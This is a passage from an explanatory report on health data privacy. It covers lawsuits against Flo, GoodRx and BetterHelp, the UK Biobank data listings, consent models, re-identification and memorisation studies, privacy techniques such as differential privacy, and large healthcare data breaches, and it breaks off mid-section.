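The other defendants settled for far less. Google agreed to pay $48 million and Flo $8 million to a class of roughly 12 million users, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Flo App's $56 Million Privacy Settlement Gets Early Nod* (2026). The analytics company Flurry's share brings the total to $59.5 million, according to *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc*, a page by the users' lawyers at Labaton Keller Sucharow. That is about $5 per user before legal fees if everyone claims. In late October 2026 the judge said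 he would give final approval and trimmed the lawyers' $19 million fee request, according to Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*.

The users also sued Flo under California's medical confidentiality law. During the trial, the judge saw "an insurmountable problem" with that claim, because the evidence did not fit the law's definitions of patients, healthcare providers or medical information. Flo settled before he ruled. A woman who gives a clinic the date of her last period may therefore have legal protection that she lacks when she types the same date into an app.

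### GoodRx and BetterHelp

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, settled with Flo over the same conduct in 2021. The settlement required Flo to get users' consent before sharing their health data but imposed no fine. Two cases in 2023 went further.

GoodRx offers discounts on prescription drugs. The FTC alleged that in 2019 the company compiled lists of people who had bought particular medicines, such as heart and blood pressure drugs, and uploaded their contact details to Facebook to find their profiles and show them health-related ads. GoodRx had promised never to share such information with advertisers. It paid a $1.5 million penalty without admitting wrongdoing, and the settlement bars it from sharing health data for advertising.

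According to the FTC, BetterHelp uploaded the email addresses of nearly 2 million current and former clients to Facebook. The list revealed mental health information because everyone on it had signed up for therapy. BetterHelp admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to stop sharing health data for advertising and to pay $7.8 million, which the FTC began sending to customers as refunds in 2024.

### Working out what nobody recorded

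Flo's app calculated the day of the menstrual cycle that Meta received; users had not entered it. Other software also infers health information from less obvious data. Developers collect measurements from people whose condition they know, train a model to find patterns linked to that condition, and apply it to people whose condition they don't know.

A watch can pick up signs of pregnancy before the wearer takes a test, because resting heart rate tends to rise in the first weeks and body temperature stays raised when it would normally fall before a period. In 2012 The New York Times described how the retailer Target used purchases of about 25 products, including unscented lotion, to estimate which customers were pregnant. Location data can point to drug use, because someone who visits a methadone clinic every morning is probably being treated for opioid addiction. Voice recordings can point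 to depression, since people with the condition often speak more slowly and with less variation in pitch.

Recent studies show how much a model can infer.

- **Heart rate, sleep and movement.** In 2025 Metwally and colleagues at Google used data from 1,165 Americans to detect insulin resistance, a common precursor of type 2 diabetes. With smartwatch data and routine blood tests, their model had an AUROC of 0.80, a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 84%.
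- **One night's sleep.** Thapa and colleagues trained a model called SleepFM on sleep recordings from about 65,000 people and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Given two people, it correctly ranked which would develop dementia sooner about 85% of the time. The recordings came from sleep clinics, which measure brain waves and breathing as well as heart rate, so a watch would probably do worse.
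- **Phone use.** Ringwald and colleagues in 2025 followed 557 adults for 15 days through their phones' records of movement, location, calls and screen use. The strongest link was with social detachment, at a correlation of 0.42, which means that the phone data accounted for about 18% of the differences between people.

These models are accurate enough to sort large numbers of people but are often wrong about individuals. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 smartwatch users, 250 of whom have insulin resistance, a model as accurate as Google's would correctly flag 190 people with the condition and wrongly flag 120 without it. A doctor could correct these errors with a blood test, but if a data broker sold the list to insurers, the 120 people wrongly flagged would have no reason to know they were on it.

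### When a company sells its customers' DNA

When a company is sold, its privacy promises continue to protect customers only if the new owner keeps them. The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with data on about 15 million customers. Its privacy policy allowed it to transfer that data in a bankruptcy. The drug company Regeneron bid $256 million, but TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, won with a bid of $305 million. More than two dozen states sued to stop any sale without each customer's consent. The court approved the sale in June 2025, and TTAM agreed to honour the existing policies and let customers delete their data.

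By then about 1.9 million people, or one in eight, had asked for their data to be deleted. Relatives who never sent in a sample had no such choice, although a customer's results also reveal something about them because a parent and child share half their DNA.

### Volunteers' records for sale

UK Biobank, a charity, holds genetic data, measurements and linked health records from about 500,000 British volunteers. In April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned it that someone was offering its data on a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba. Murray told Parliament that three listings appeared to offer the data, and at least one seemed to cover all 500,000 volunteers (*Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, 2026). The records held no names or addresses, but a buyer with other information might still have been able to identify someone.

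An oversight committee report from UK Biobank (2026) explains that in one case a postgraduate student used a colleague's login to export the records, which included diagnosis codes, and in another a temporary employee got in through a registered researcher's account. Nobody had hacked the charity. Researchers could download their results from its online platform, and no one checked whether the files also contained volunteers' records. The charity believes the sellers sold nothing, but its account of how the data got out relies heavily on the institutions whose staff took it.

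UK Biobank had vetted these projects before giving them access. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, therefore argue that initial approval is not enough, and that institutions should remain accountable for what happens to the data afterwards. They are concerned about data moving out of approved research into places where nobody oversees it, but do not object to sharing data or to companies or foreign researchers using it.

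### How a loss of privacy hurts people

The same fact can do different kinds of harm depending on who receives it. A woman might tell an app that she is trying to get pregnant. If a friend finds out before she is ready, the harm is exposure. An employer who finds out might pass her over for promotion. An advertiser can target her when she is anxious after months of trying. If she later loses the pregnancy in a place where abortion is a crime, a prosecutor could use the app's records as evidence that she had been pregnant.

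Exposure is the easiest of these harms to prove. The women who represented Flo's users testified that they were embarrassed, and the court held that the injury occurred when the data was recorded, regardless of what happened later. Discrimination by insurers and employers is much harder to prove because rejected applicants seldom learn which data affected the decision. The GoodRx case shows that companies target ads at people based on their illnesses, but not how often those ads lead people to buy drugs they don't need.

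Health data has already led to criminal charges. In 2017, Ohio prosecutors charged Ross Compton with arson after police obtained data from his pacemaker. A cardiologist judged that his heart rate did not fit his account of packing and carrying belongings out of his burning house. Compton died before the case came to trial.

### Patients who keep things from their doctors

People who fear these harms may tell their doctors less, which can lead to injury. A woman who doesn't want a record that she is trying to conceive might not tell her doctor, who may then keep prescribing valproate, an epilepsy drug that can cause birth defects. A program that renews prescriptions would be no safer, because it relies on her answers and her record, and neither would include her plans.

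In a 2014 study by Agaku and colleagues, which used a US national survey of 3,959 adults, about 12% said they had at some time withheld information from a healthcare provider because they worried about privacy or security. The figure is old and depends on people's memory and honesty, and the survey did not record whether anyone came to harm.

Patients probably withhold information from clinicians more to avoid judgment than to protect their privacy. Levy and colleagues surveyed about 4,500 US adults in 2018 and found that 61% to 81%, depending on the sample, had kept something medically relevant from a clinician, most often because they did not want to be judged or lectured. Better data protection would do little to ease that concern.

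Few UK Biobank volunteers have left. The charity wrote to about 425,000 people after the listings came to light, and by 22 May, 158 (about one in 2,700) had confirmed that they were withdrawing. Earlier press reports about insurance companies using the data led to 31 withdrawals, and reports about researchers in China led to 166. These volunteers had already chosen to share their records, so they are probably more trusting than most patients, and the numbers leave out people the news discouraged from joining a study. Volunteers who heard the news from the media first were the most upset, and the tone of responses improved once the charity had contacted volunteers directly.

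### Three kinds of consent

**Broad consent** is a single agreement to future research that nobody can yet describe in detail. UK Biobank uses it, and Murray told Parliament that the volunteers knew researchers around the world would use their data. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data* explains that independent ethics reviewers approve the arrangement as a whole, and UK Biobank then decides on each application. This makes large studies practical, but someone who joined in 2006 could hardly have imagined what AI models would do with the data. Withdrawing also has limits, because until 2024 researchers could download most of the data to their own computers, and the charity is still working out how to make sure they delete it.

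**Specific consent** covers one named use. It gives people the clearest choice but is the hardest type of consent to scale. UK Biobank, for example, could not ask roughly 15% of its original volunteers to consent to a new project, because about 57,000 have died, 10,000 have asked not to be contacted and 9,000 have no valid contact details. Many of the rest might not reply.

Health data collected for a narrow purpose also tends to be used more widely. Researchers trained an AI model called Foresight on NHS records of 57 million people in England to predict their future health. In 2025 family doctors' representatives objected that the NHS had collected the records for Covid research, and the project stopped. *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), by the campaign group medConfidential, accuses the project's leaders of working around patients' choices. It also argues that the records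 are still personal data with the names removed, and that the finished model may contain some of them in a form that nobody can check.

**Dynamic consent** lets people see each proposed use, usually on a website or app, and change their minds at any time. It would answer much of the criticism of the other two, but people have to keep making decisions for years. If they stop responding, the study must either assume yes, which amounts to broad consent, or assume no and lose their data. Dynamic consent also favours people who are comfortable online. UK Biobank had no valid email address for about 112,000 of the 425,000 people it contacted, more than a quarter.

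Consumer apps usually rely on a much weaker form of consent, a privacy policy that users accept when they sign up. Flo's policy falsely described how users' data would be used, and no form of consent works if that description is false.

### The case for secondary use

Much of what is known about unsafe medical AI comes from secondary use of patient records. Obermeyer and colleagues needed patients' bills and diagnoses to show the racial bias in the spending-based algorithm. The 2026 test of version 2 of Epic's sepsis model required records from four health systems to show how many of its alarms were false. A hospital that used its records only for treatment could not do either kind of study, and its patients would face the same errors without anyone knowing.

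Research that leads to treatments also needs the data. UK Biobank's data has led to thousands of discoveries since 2012, according to the charity's *A message to our participants*, and Murray cited work on predicting dementia and detecting Parkinson's disease earlier. The charity has an interest in promoting its own value, but researchers in many countries depend on it. When it shut its platform on 23 April, it had to email more than 28,000 of them. Some reported missed thesis deadlines and stalled projects they had already paid for. The platform was due to reopen in phases from September 2026, according to BioNews' *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations*.

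Refusals to share data can also make models less fair. If people from one ethnic group have more reason to distrust a health service and opt out more often, developers will have fewer records from that group to train and test on, and will have more trouble finding errors that affect its members. Pressing these patients to share more would not remove their reasons for distrust.

medConfidential, for all its criticism, wants this research to continue with the records of people who agree to it. It proposes that developers build and test models inside a secure system and take out only their findings, such as which patients benefit from a drug, while the model itself stays inside. Staff can check a finding of that kind before it leaves. The drawback is that a hospital could not simply install the finished model, so a tool that worked well might take longer to reach patients.

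## Technical protection of health data

Keeping a trained model inside a secure system, as medConfidential proposes, is one of several ways to learn from health records while protecting patients. Others include collecting less data, removing names, leaving the records at each hospital, adding random noise, creating artificial patient records and computing on encrypted data. None of them stops every attacker, and most reduce accuracy somewhat.

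| Method | Protects against | What defeats it | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting less, processing on the device | Leaks from a company's servers | Anything the device still sends | Developers have fewer cases to learn from |
| Removing identifiers | Casual recognition of a patient | Matching the remaining details with another source | Software also deletes medical facts |
| Federated learning | Copying records to a central site | Reading patients' data out of model updates | Depends on how much the hospitals differ |
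| Differential privacy | Learning about one person from a result | A loose privacy limit or many repeated questions | Large under strict limits, especially for small groups |
| Synthetic data | Handing real records to outsiders | A generator that copies real patients | Rare conditions become rarer |
| Encrypted or isolated computation | Snooping by whoever runs the computers | Authorised users, or results that reveal individuals | Little or none, but the work is slower |

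### Collecting less

Data that never leaves a person's watch or phone cannot leak from a company's server. *Privacy Preservation for Wireless Sensor Networks in Healthcare* (Saleh, Chibelushi et al., 2020) calls this "hard privacy", because people who share very little data have to trust fewer others. "Soft privacy" relies on consent, access rules and audits, so people have to trust whoever holds their data to be honest and competent.

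A watch that detects cardiac arrest could send the wearer's location constantly or only after it detects an arrest. Continuous tracking reveals far more than an ambulance crew needs. *Ethics of Wearable-Based Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Detection* cites a researcher who mapped one week of his own movements, and the map revealed where he lived and worked.

Processing health data on the device doesn't protect it if another component sends the data out, as Facebook's software did inside Flo's app. On-device processing also leaves the manufacturer with little evidence about errors. If a watch misses a cardiac arrest and deletes the readings, nobody can find out why it missed the arrest, and developers can't use the case to improve the algorithm.

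### Removing identifiers

US health privacy rules (HIPAA) let a hospital share records without asking patients once it has removed 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and addresses, or once an expert has judged the remaining risk of identifying patients very small. The data company nference used typical methods to prepare the records used in *Weight-loss dynamics with tirzepatide versus semaglutide*, a comparison of two obesity drugs. It replaced identity numbers with codes, shifted dates and made locations less precise. Its software also searched doctors' notes for personal details and found more than 99% of them.

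Clinical notes are harder to de-identify than tables because a name can appear anywhere in the text. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (Ford, Pillinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best programs find 97% to 99% of identifiers in test notes. In 1,000 notes with ten identifiers each, a program that finds 98% would miss 200. Performance can be much worse at another hospital. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained model that found only 39% of the names in another hospital's nursing notes, while simple dictionary programs found 97%.

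Programs that remove names and other identifiers from medical notes also delete text that identifies no one. About a quarter of what one early program removed was not an identifier, and when researchers used it on notes in other languages, the share rose to more than three-quarters. To hide the names that software misses, some hospitals replace each detected name with an invented one, so that a reader cannot tell which names are real.

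The details that remain in health data after de-identification can still identify someone when combined. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that sex, date of birth and postcode together identify most Americans. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) points out that in children's cancer care, a named hospital, a rare diagnosis and a date can identify a patient.

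An attacker also needs outside information to identify a patient in shared data. *Guidelines for sharing individual level patient data* gives the example of an insurer that finds a record of a woman born in 1963 with an HbA1c of 7.2 in a published study. To use that result, the insurer must know that one of its customers took part and which row of the table is hers.

### How often re-identification succeeds

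Re-identification means linking data stripped of names back to the person it describes. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested re-identification on 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital.

1. They removed identifiers with a widely used program.
2. They trained a language model to predict six facts from the remaining text: sex, borough, local income, type of insurance, and the year and month of the note.
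3. They searched a full list of patients for people who matched the predictions.
4. They picked one match at random.

The model predicted patients' sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time. Removing identifiers lowered its AUROC for predicting borough only slightly, from 0.83 to 0.78. With the diagnosis alone, the AUROC was 0.59. At best, the attack identified the right patient 0.34% of the time, about 37 times as often as guessing the most common value for each fact.

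At that rate, the attack would expose about 170 patients in MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of US hospital records. But the attacker would also name tens of thousands of wrong people and could not tell which guesses were right without more information. The attack also assumes a complete patient list that includes the month of each note. Jiang and colleagues argue that real attackers could do better than a random pick, for example by checking social media.

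Ford and colleagues found only six published attempts to re-identify people in health data. Just one involved data that met an existing de-identification standard, and it re-identified 0.013% of people. With so few published attempts, this is weak evidence that de-identified health data is safe.

Body signals are harder to anonymise than text. In *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recognise people from electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The model identified people with 85% accuracy in data from 109 participants. It wrongly matched 15.6% of people who were not in its training data and wrongly rejected 12.8% of people who were.

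Suppose an attacker holds ECGs from 1,000 people, ten of whom are in a public dataset. At the model's error rates, it would flag about nine of the ten as matches, along with about 154 of the other 990, so only about one match in 19 would be correct. A recording made years later on a different device would probably be harder to match, because the researchers trained and tested the model on recordings from the same public collections.

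Fitness trackers carry a similar risk. The studies reviewed in *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI* all reported high accuracy at matching recordings to a wearer, even from small fragments. A match does not by itself reveal the wearer's name.

Human memory is a weaker threat. In *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk*, 33 radiologists viewed chest X-rays that they had read at least a day earlier, mixed with new ones. They remembered half of the repeated images but also claimed to remember 20% of the new ones. If a set of 1,000 X-rays included one patient they had seen before, only 0.25% of the X-rays they claimed to remember would be that patient's.

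### What a trained model can reveal

A model can leak information about patients to attackers even if nobody outside the hospital ever sees the patients' records.

- **Membership inference** works out whether a person was in the training data. The attacker already has the person's record and measures how well the model predicts it. Models tend to fit the records they trained on better than new ones, so an unusually good fit suggests that the person was included. If the training data came from an HIV clinic, inclusion alone reveals the diagnosis.
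- **Extraction of memorised records** draws out details the attacker did not have. The attacker gives the model the start of a patient's record, and the model continues it with text from the original.

It can be hard to tell whether a health model has memorised patient records or learned medical knowledge. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour et al., 2025) explains that a good model should predict tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough. If it predicts tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with only high blood pressure and knee pain, it may be repeating a real patient's record. The paper tests for this by changing a personal detail, such as age, and keeping the rest of the prompt the same. If a small change makes the prediction disappear, the model has probably memorised one patient's record.

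Language models can leak patient data they were trained on. For *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), Li, Qian and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3 on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health, deliberately leaving the identifiers in. The model reproduced 3,192 protected details: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Some of the names may have been doctors' rather than patients'.

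The researchers also read 200 of the outputs that overlapped most with real records. They found 30 identifiers that detection software had missed and 98 other sensitive details, such as alcohol problems and family relationships. Memorisation rose sharply by the third or fourth round of training, while diagnostic accuracy improved until the seventh. Stopping training earlier would therefore have protected patients better but produced a less accurate model.

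Models trained on coded records, which list diagnoses, drugs and test results instead of free text, leaked much less information in tests. Tonekaboni and colleagues could not reliably tell whether a patient's data had been used to train one such model. The model predicted mental health diagnoses poorly from a patient's age alone (AUROC 0.60) and better from the first 50 entries in the record (0.72), but much of that gain could be ordinary medical inference.

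In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) gave each of 228,508 patients a random label, A or B, and trained a model on the labelled records. Medical knowledge does not help predict a random label, so a model can recover it only by memorising. The AUROC for predicting the label was 0.549 for patients in the training data and 0.500, equal to chance, for new patients. When the researchers trained a model on just 1,000 patients for too long, the AUROC for those patients was 1.000.

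They also prompted the model with just enough of a record to single out one patient and counted how often it generated a depression diagnosis. It did so in 16.4% of attempts for patients with depression in the training data and 16.8% for patients with depression outside it, so this test showed no sign that the model was revealing diagnoses from its training records.

The results suggest that leakage is worst when developers train a large model on a small number of patients, although no single study varied both model size and the number of patients. Average leakage can also hide a few people whose data is exposed. Tonekaboni and colleagues recommend separate checks for patients with rare diagnoses and for those over 85, who make up about 5% of the MIMIC data and are easier to identify.

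### Federated learning

Federated learning trains a shared model at several hospitals while each keeps its own records. A central server sends out the model, each hospital trains it on its patients and returns the changed weights, and the server averages them. Larger hospitals count for more:

w = Σ<sub>k</sub> (n<sub>k</sub> ÷ n) · w<sub>k</sub>

Here w<sub>k</sub> is the set of weights from hospital k, n<sub>k</sub> is its number of patients and n is the total. The server then sends out the averaged model and the cycle repeats.

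The model updates that hospitals send can reveal patients' data. Suppose a simple logistic model gives a patient a 20% risk of an illness, and the patient develops it. The error is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Before scaling, the update contains this error and the error multiplied by each of the patient's measurements. For a 70-year-old with an HbA1c of 9, the hospital would send −0.8, −56 and −7.2. Anyone who sees the update can divide the last two numbers by the first to recover 70 and 9. In practice, hospitals train on many patients at once, which mixes their data and makes recovery harder.

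Secure aggregation hides each hospital's update and reveals only the total. Suppose three hospitals have 12, 7 and 20 cases. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one hospital adds and the other subtracts. If A and B agree on 500, B and C on 300, and A and C on 800, they send:

- A: 12 + 500 + 800 = 1,312
- B: 7 − 500 + 300 = −193
- C: 20 − 300 − 800 = −1,080

The secret numbers cancel, leaving the true total of 39. The server's operator learns nothing else unless it colludes with some of the hospitals. But the finished model can still contain memorised patient data, however well the hospitals hid their updates.

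How much accuracy is lost by averaging hospitals' models depends on how similar the hospitals are. If one hospital measures lactate only when staff suspect sepsis and another measures it in every patient, the averaged model may work poorly at both. Engineers would also struggle to find the cause because they can't look at both sets of records.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a computation reveals. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person. A computation M satisfies the limit if, for every set of possible results S:

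P[M(D) in S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · P[M(D′) in S] + δ

The number ε, often called the privacy budget, sets how strict the limit is. At ε = 1, including one person's data can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. The number δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

Randomised response, an old survey method, is a simple example of differential privacy. Suppose a survey asks people whether they have a certain condition, and each person secretly tosses a coin. On heads, they tell the truth. On tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Each person therefore gives the true answer with probability 3/4. A "yes" is three times as likely from someone with the condition as from someone without it, so e<sup>ε</sup> = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

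If 20% have the condition, the expected share of "yes" answers is:

0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.35

The researchers know the odds of the coins, so they can work backwards:

(0.35 − 0.25) ÷ (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.20

They recover the true 20% but cannot be sure about anyone. A "yes" raises the chance that a person has the condition from 20% to 43%. The price is a larger random error. The standard error of the estimate for n people is:

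√(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ n) ÷ 0.5

| People surveyed | Standard error with the coins | Standard error with honest answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0 point | 0.4 points |
| 100 | 9.5 points | 4.0 points |

For a group of 100, the answers are consistent with anything from about 1% to 39%, a range too wide to be much use. A national survey could give a good estimate for the whole population but a nearly worthless one for a small ethnic group or people with a rare disease.

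Noise reduces accuracy less when a trusted hospital holds the real answers and adds noise only to the total. With the privacy parameter ε set to ln 3, the hospital can publish a count with a typical error of about 1.3 patients, whatever the size of the group. Percentages are still less accurate for small groups, with an error of more than 6 percentage points for 20 patients compared with about 0.01 for 10,000.

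Each new question weakens the protection by using up more of the budget. If people answered the same question five times, flipping new coins each time, the limit of 3 would become 3<sup>5</sup> = 243. The method also does not hide facts about whole groups. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, people learn something about every smoker, including those who did not take part.

### Accuracy under differential privacy

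Developers train an AI model with differential privacy by limiting how much each record can change the model at each step and then adding noise. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets, varying what the model learned before private training.

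| Earlier training | AUROC without privacy | AUROC at ε ≤ 1 | AUROC at ε ≤ 1, worst age or sex group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Labelled everyday photographs | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Unlabelled web images | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Chest X-rays, with differential privacy | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

Without privacy protection, the choice of earlier training made little difference as long as the model had some, but under the strict privacy limit it determined whether the model was usable. Even the best model lost accuracy under this limit, with average sensitivity falling from 81.0% to 77.9% and specificity from 78.1% to 72.1%. The drop in specificity means 60 more false alarms per 1,000 people without a particular finding.

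The best model's earlier training used 153,255 X-rays without differential privacy, leaving those patients unprotected. Protecting them too, at a looser limit of about ε = 8, lowered AUROC by another 5 points. The guarantee also applies to each X-ray rather than each patient, so for someone with four X-rays in the data, the limit of 2.7 at ε = 1 loosens to about 55.

Patients aged 70 or over were the worst-served group in 20 of 25 combinations of dataset and earlier training. However, the gap between groups can shrink without any group being better served. For the model first trained on everyday photographs, the gap between age groups narrowed slightly with privacy protection, from 6.6 to 6.2 points, only because accuracy fell for everyone. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues recommend reporting the worst-served group's accuracy alongside the gap.

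Other research has found mixed results. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) cites several studies in which private training widened gaps for under-represented groups, while an earlier study of a large set of chest X-rays found little such effect by age or sex. The review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025) found that most studies check fairness at only one privacy level, so it is hard to know at what level the harm begins.

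Developers could avoid much of the accuracy loss by choosing a looser privacy limit. A review of 74 studies (cited in Tayebi Arasteh et al.) found that models stay clinically useful near ε = 10 and commonly lose accuracy near ε = 1. But at ε = 10 the formal limit is a factor of about 22,000, which is a very weak guarantee. Real attacks usually achieve less than the formula allows, so such a model may be safe in practice, but its developers would have to test it to show that.

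### Synthetic data

A generator trained on real records can produce records of invented patients with similar patterns of illness and treatment, which lets researchers write and test software without seeing real records. *Membership inference attacks against synthetic health data* (Zhang, Yan and Malin, 2022) found that partly synthetic records, which keep some real values, were highly vulnerable to membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a person's record was in the training data. Fully synthetic records were only slightly vulnerable.

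Fully synthetic datasets can still be unsafe despite that finding. A generator is itself a trained model, and if it is trained too long on too few patients, it can reproduce their data, as the model trained on 1,000 patients reproduced their labels. Hospitals can limit this by training the generator with differential privacy, but *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* reports that the resulting data often worsens fairness for minority groups, even when overall accuracy is maintained.

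Synthetic data can also leave out rare events. The model that Tonekaboni and colleagues tested generated uncommon entries less often than they occur in real records. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 5,000, the synthetic patients may never have it, and software developed only on their data would not learn to warn of it. Developers therefore still need to test a finished tool on real patients.

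### Encrypted and isolated computation

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer perform calculations on data without decrypting it. A hospital could encrypt a patient's record, send it to a cloud company that runs a risk model on it, and decrypt the score that comes back. The score is almost as accurate as one calculated from unencrypted data, but producing it takes far more computing. A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor, is faster but requires trust in the chip's maker. Neither method stops the score from revealing something about the patient.

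Many health services let approved researchers work on records only inside a secure data environment, a system that the health service controls. Staff check the results before releasing them. Ford and colleagues compare it to a reference library, where readers use the books but cannot take them home. The South London and Maudsley mental health trust has run such an environment since about 2008, and a patient-led committee reviews each research application. More than 300 papers have used its data.

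Ford and colleagues estimate the risk for notes in such a system by multiplying three probabilities: that the software misses an identifier, that an attacker recognises it among the invented names, and that the attacker gains access to the system. They judge the result to be close to zero. They also know of no patient who has been re-identified or harmed through the sharing of UK health data. One of them works for Akrivia Health, which runs such systems for English mental health trusts.

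A student used a colleague's login to export UK Biobank records, which is a reason for caution about the third probability. The lack of known victims is also weak evidence that no one was harmed, because discrimination by insurers or employers is hard to prove.

### How privacy protection can hide safety problems

To find out why a device injured someone, investigators need that person's detailed data, which most of these methods remove or blur.

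- **Deleted data.** If a clinic deletes the recording of a visit once the doctor has signed the note, nobody can later check whether the AI scribe left out a drug allergy.
- **Shifted dates.** Tandem's faulty iPhone app came out in February 2024. If a hospital moved each patient's dates by a different random number of days, an analyst could not see that the injuries began after the release.
- **Missing groups.** Obermeyer and colleagues could find racial bias only because they knew patients' race. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues could not check for it because their X-ray lists did not record race.
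- **Added noise.** Suppose a software fault raises hospital admissions among a clinic's 200 pump users from one a month to three. Random noise of about 1.3 patients could easily hide the rise or create a false one.
- **Deleted medical facts.** Designers of programs that remove identifiers have long preferred to delete too much, according to *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting*, because a missed name is a privacy breach and an extra deletion only removes clinical content. But if a program mistakes "Addison" for a surname, it removes a diagnosis of Addison's disease, and the patient's later collapse becomes harder to explain.

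As a compromise, a hospital could hold full records, including race and exact dates, in a secure data environment for safety work and publish only summaries with added noise. Bias checks would still be possible, but only for people with access to the full records.

Developers can also redact personal details from a system's logs. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends logs that reveal any tampering and contain as little personal information as possible. An insulin pump's log could store the software version, the readings, the doses and the number of days since the last update, but no name or calendar date. Investigators could then reconstruct most faults. The readings might still identify the wearer to someone who has another copy of them, as the ECG study suggests.

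Manufacturers could also keep detailed data on the device for a limited time. If a watch stored its last few hours of readings, doctors could retrieve them after a missed cardiac arrest, and the manufacturer would never hold data on wearers who had no problem. However, the watch would have to keep those readings until someone asked for them, and a family might not think to ask for weeks.

After a serious injury, investigators may need to identify the patient to compare the log with the hospital record. A hospital can replace the names in the log with codes and have a separate team keep the list that matches codes to names, opening it only for approved investigations. This protects patients from most people who see the log, but anyone who steals both the log and the list can identify the patients.

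## Cyberattacks on health data and care

Criminals can steal, lock or alter the data that hospitals keep for treating patients or investigating accidents. Security engineers describe these attacks as breaches of confidentiality (only authorised people can read the data), availability (staff can use it when they need it) and integrity (nobody has changed it without permission). Loss of confidentiality mainly harms privacy, while loss of availability or integrity mainly harms safety.

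A single cyberattack often both disrupts care and exposes patients' data. In a typical ransomware attack, criminals copy a hospital's files and then encrypt the originals so that staff can't open them. They demand money to unlock the files and to keep the copies private. In June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis this way, a company that tests blood for several London hospitals. Most of its testing stopped, and the attackers later published files that included patients' names and descriptions of their tests.

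### Stolen records

The largest known theft of health data happened in February 2024 at Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims for much of the US health system. The US health department's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions* puts the number of people affected at about 192.7 million, more than half the US population. The largest breach since then, at the back-office company Conduent, affected about a third as many people.

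| Organisation | Break-in | People affected | Status of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Healthcare, insurance claims | February 2024 | 192.7 million | Company's report to the regulator |
| Conduent, back-office services | Reported in October 2025 | 62.2 million | Regulator's public list |
| Oracle Health, medical record software | From January 2025 | Almost 20 million | Press reports of Texas data |
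| DentaQuest, dental insurance | May 2026 | More than 15 million | Company's report to the regulator |
| Aflac, insurance | Disclosed in June 2025 | 13.9 million | Regulator's public list |
| NYC Health + Hospitals, public hospitals | November 2025 to February 2026 | At least 1.8 million | Confirmed by the health system |

The Conduent and Aflac figures come from The HIPAA Journal's *Largest Healthcare Data Breaches of 2025*. As of 11 August, the DentaQuest breach was the largest health breach reported to the US government in 2026 (Hughes, 2026, *DentaQuest breach exposes data of 15M people, a record this year*).

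Most of the organisations in the table are suppliers or insurers, not hospitals. One supplier can hold records from hundreds of hospitals, so a few break-ins account for most of the people affected. In 2025, US organisations reported 772 breaches that each affected at least 500 people, the most in any year. They affected 139.7 million people in total, less than half the 2024 figure, mainly because no breach was as large as the one at Change Healthcare in 2024.

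Early counts of the people affected by a breach can be far too low. Change Healthcare first reported 500, the minimum for the public list, and Conduent's total rose from 42,616 to 62,224,658. The list still showed a placeholder of 501 for Oracle Health in October 2026, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Almost 20 Million Individuals Affected by 2025 Data Breach at Oracle Health/Cerner*. Some of Oracle's hospital customers did not learn which of their patients were affected until November 2025, about ten months after the break-in, so those patients could not protect themselves in the meantime.

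Criminals, by contrast, have an incentive to exaggerate. SC Media's *Data extortion group claims 12 million patient records stolen from NYC Health* (2026) reports that a group called LeakNet claims to hold data on 12 million people from NYC Health + Hospitals, a figure nobody has confirmed. The group's screenshots appear to show HIV records and mental health diagnoses. The confirmed theft included biometric data, which are identifying body measurements such as fingerprints. Patients can't replace a fingerprint or a diagnosis the way they can a stolen card number.

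### Hospitals without their systems

When records or laboratory systems go down, staff switch to paper, postpone non-urgent care and divert some ambulances to other hospitals. *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022* (Van Alstin, 2026) reports a count that the Health Management Academy compiled from news reports and announcements. Some of the incidents are missing from federal records, and the count will have missed any that were never made public.

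Four more hospitals were in trouble in autumn 2026:

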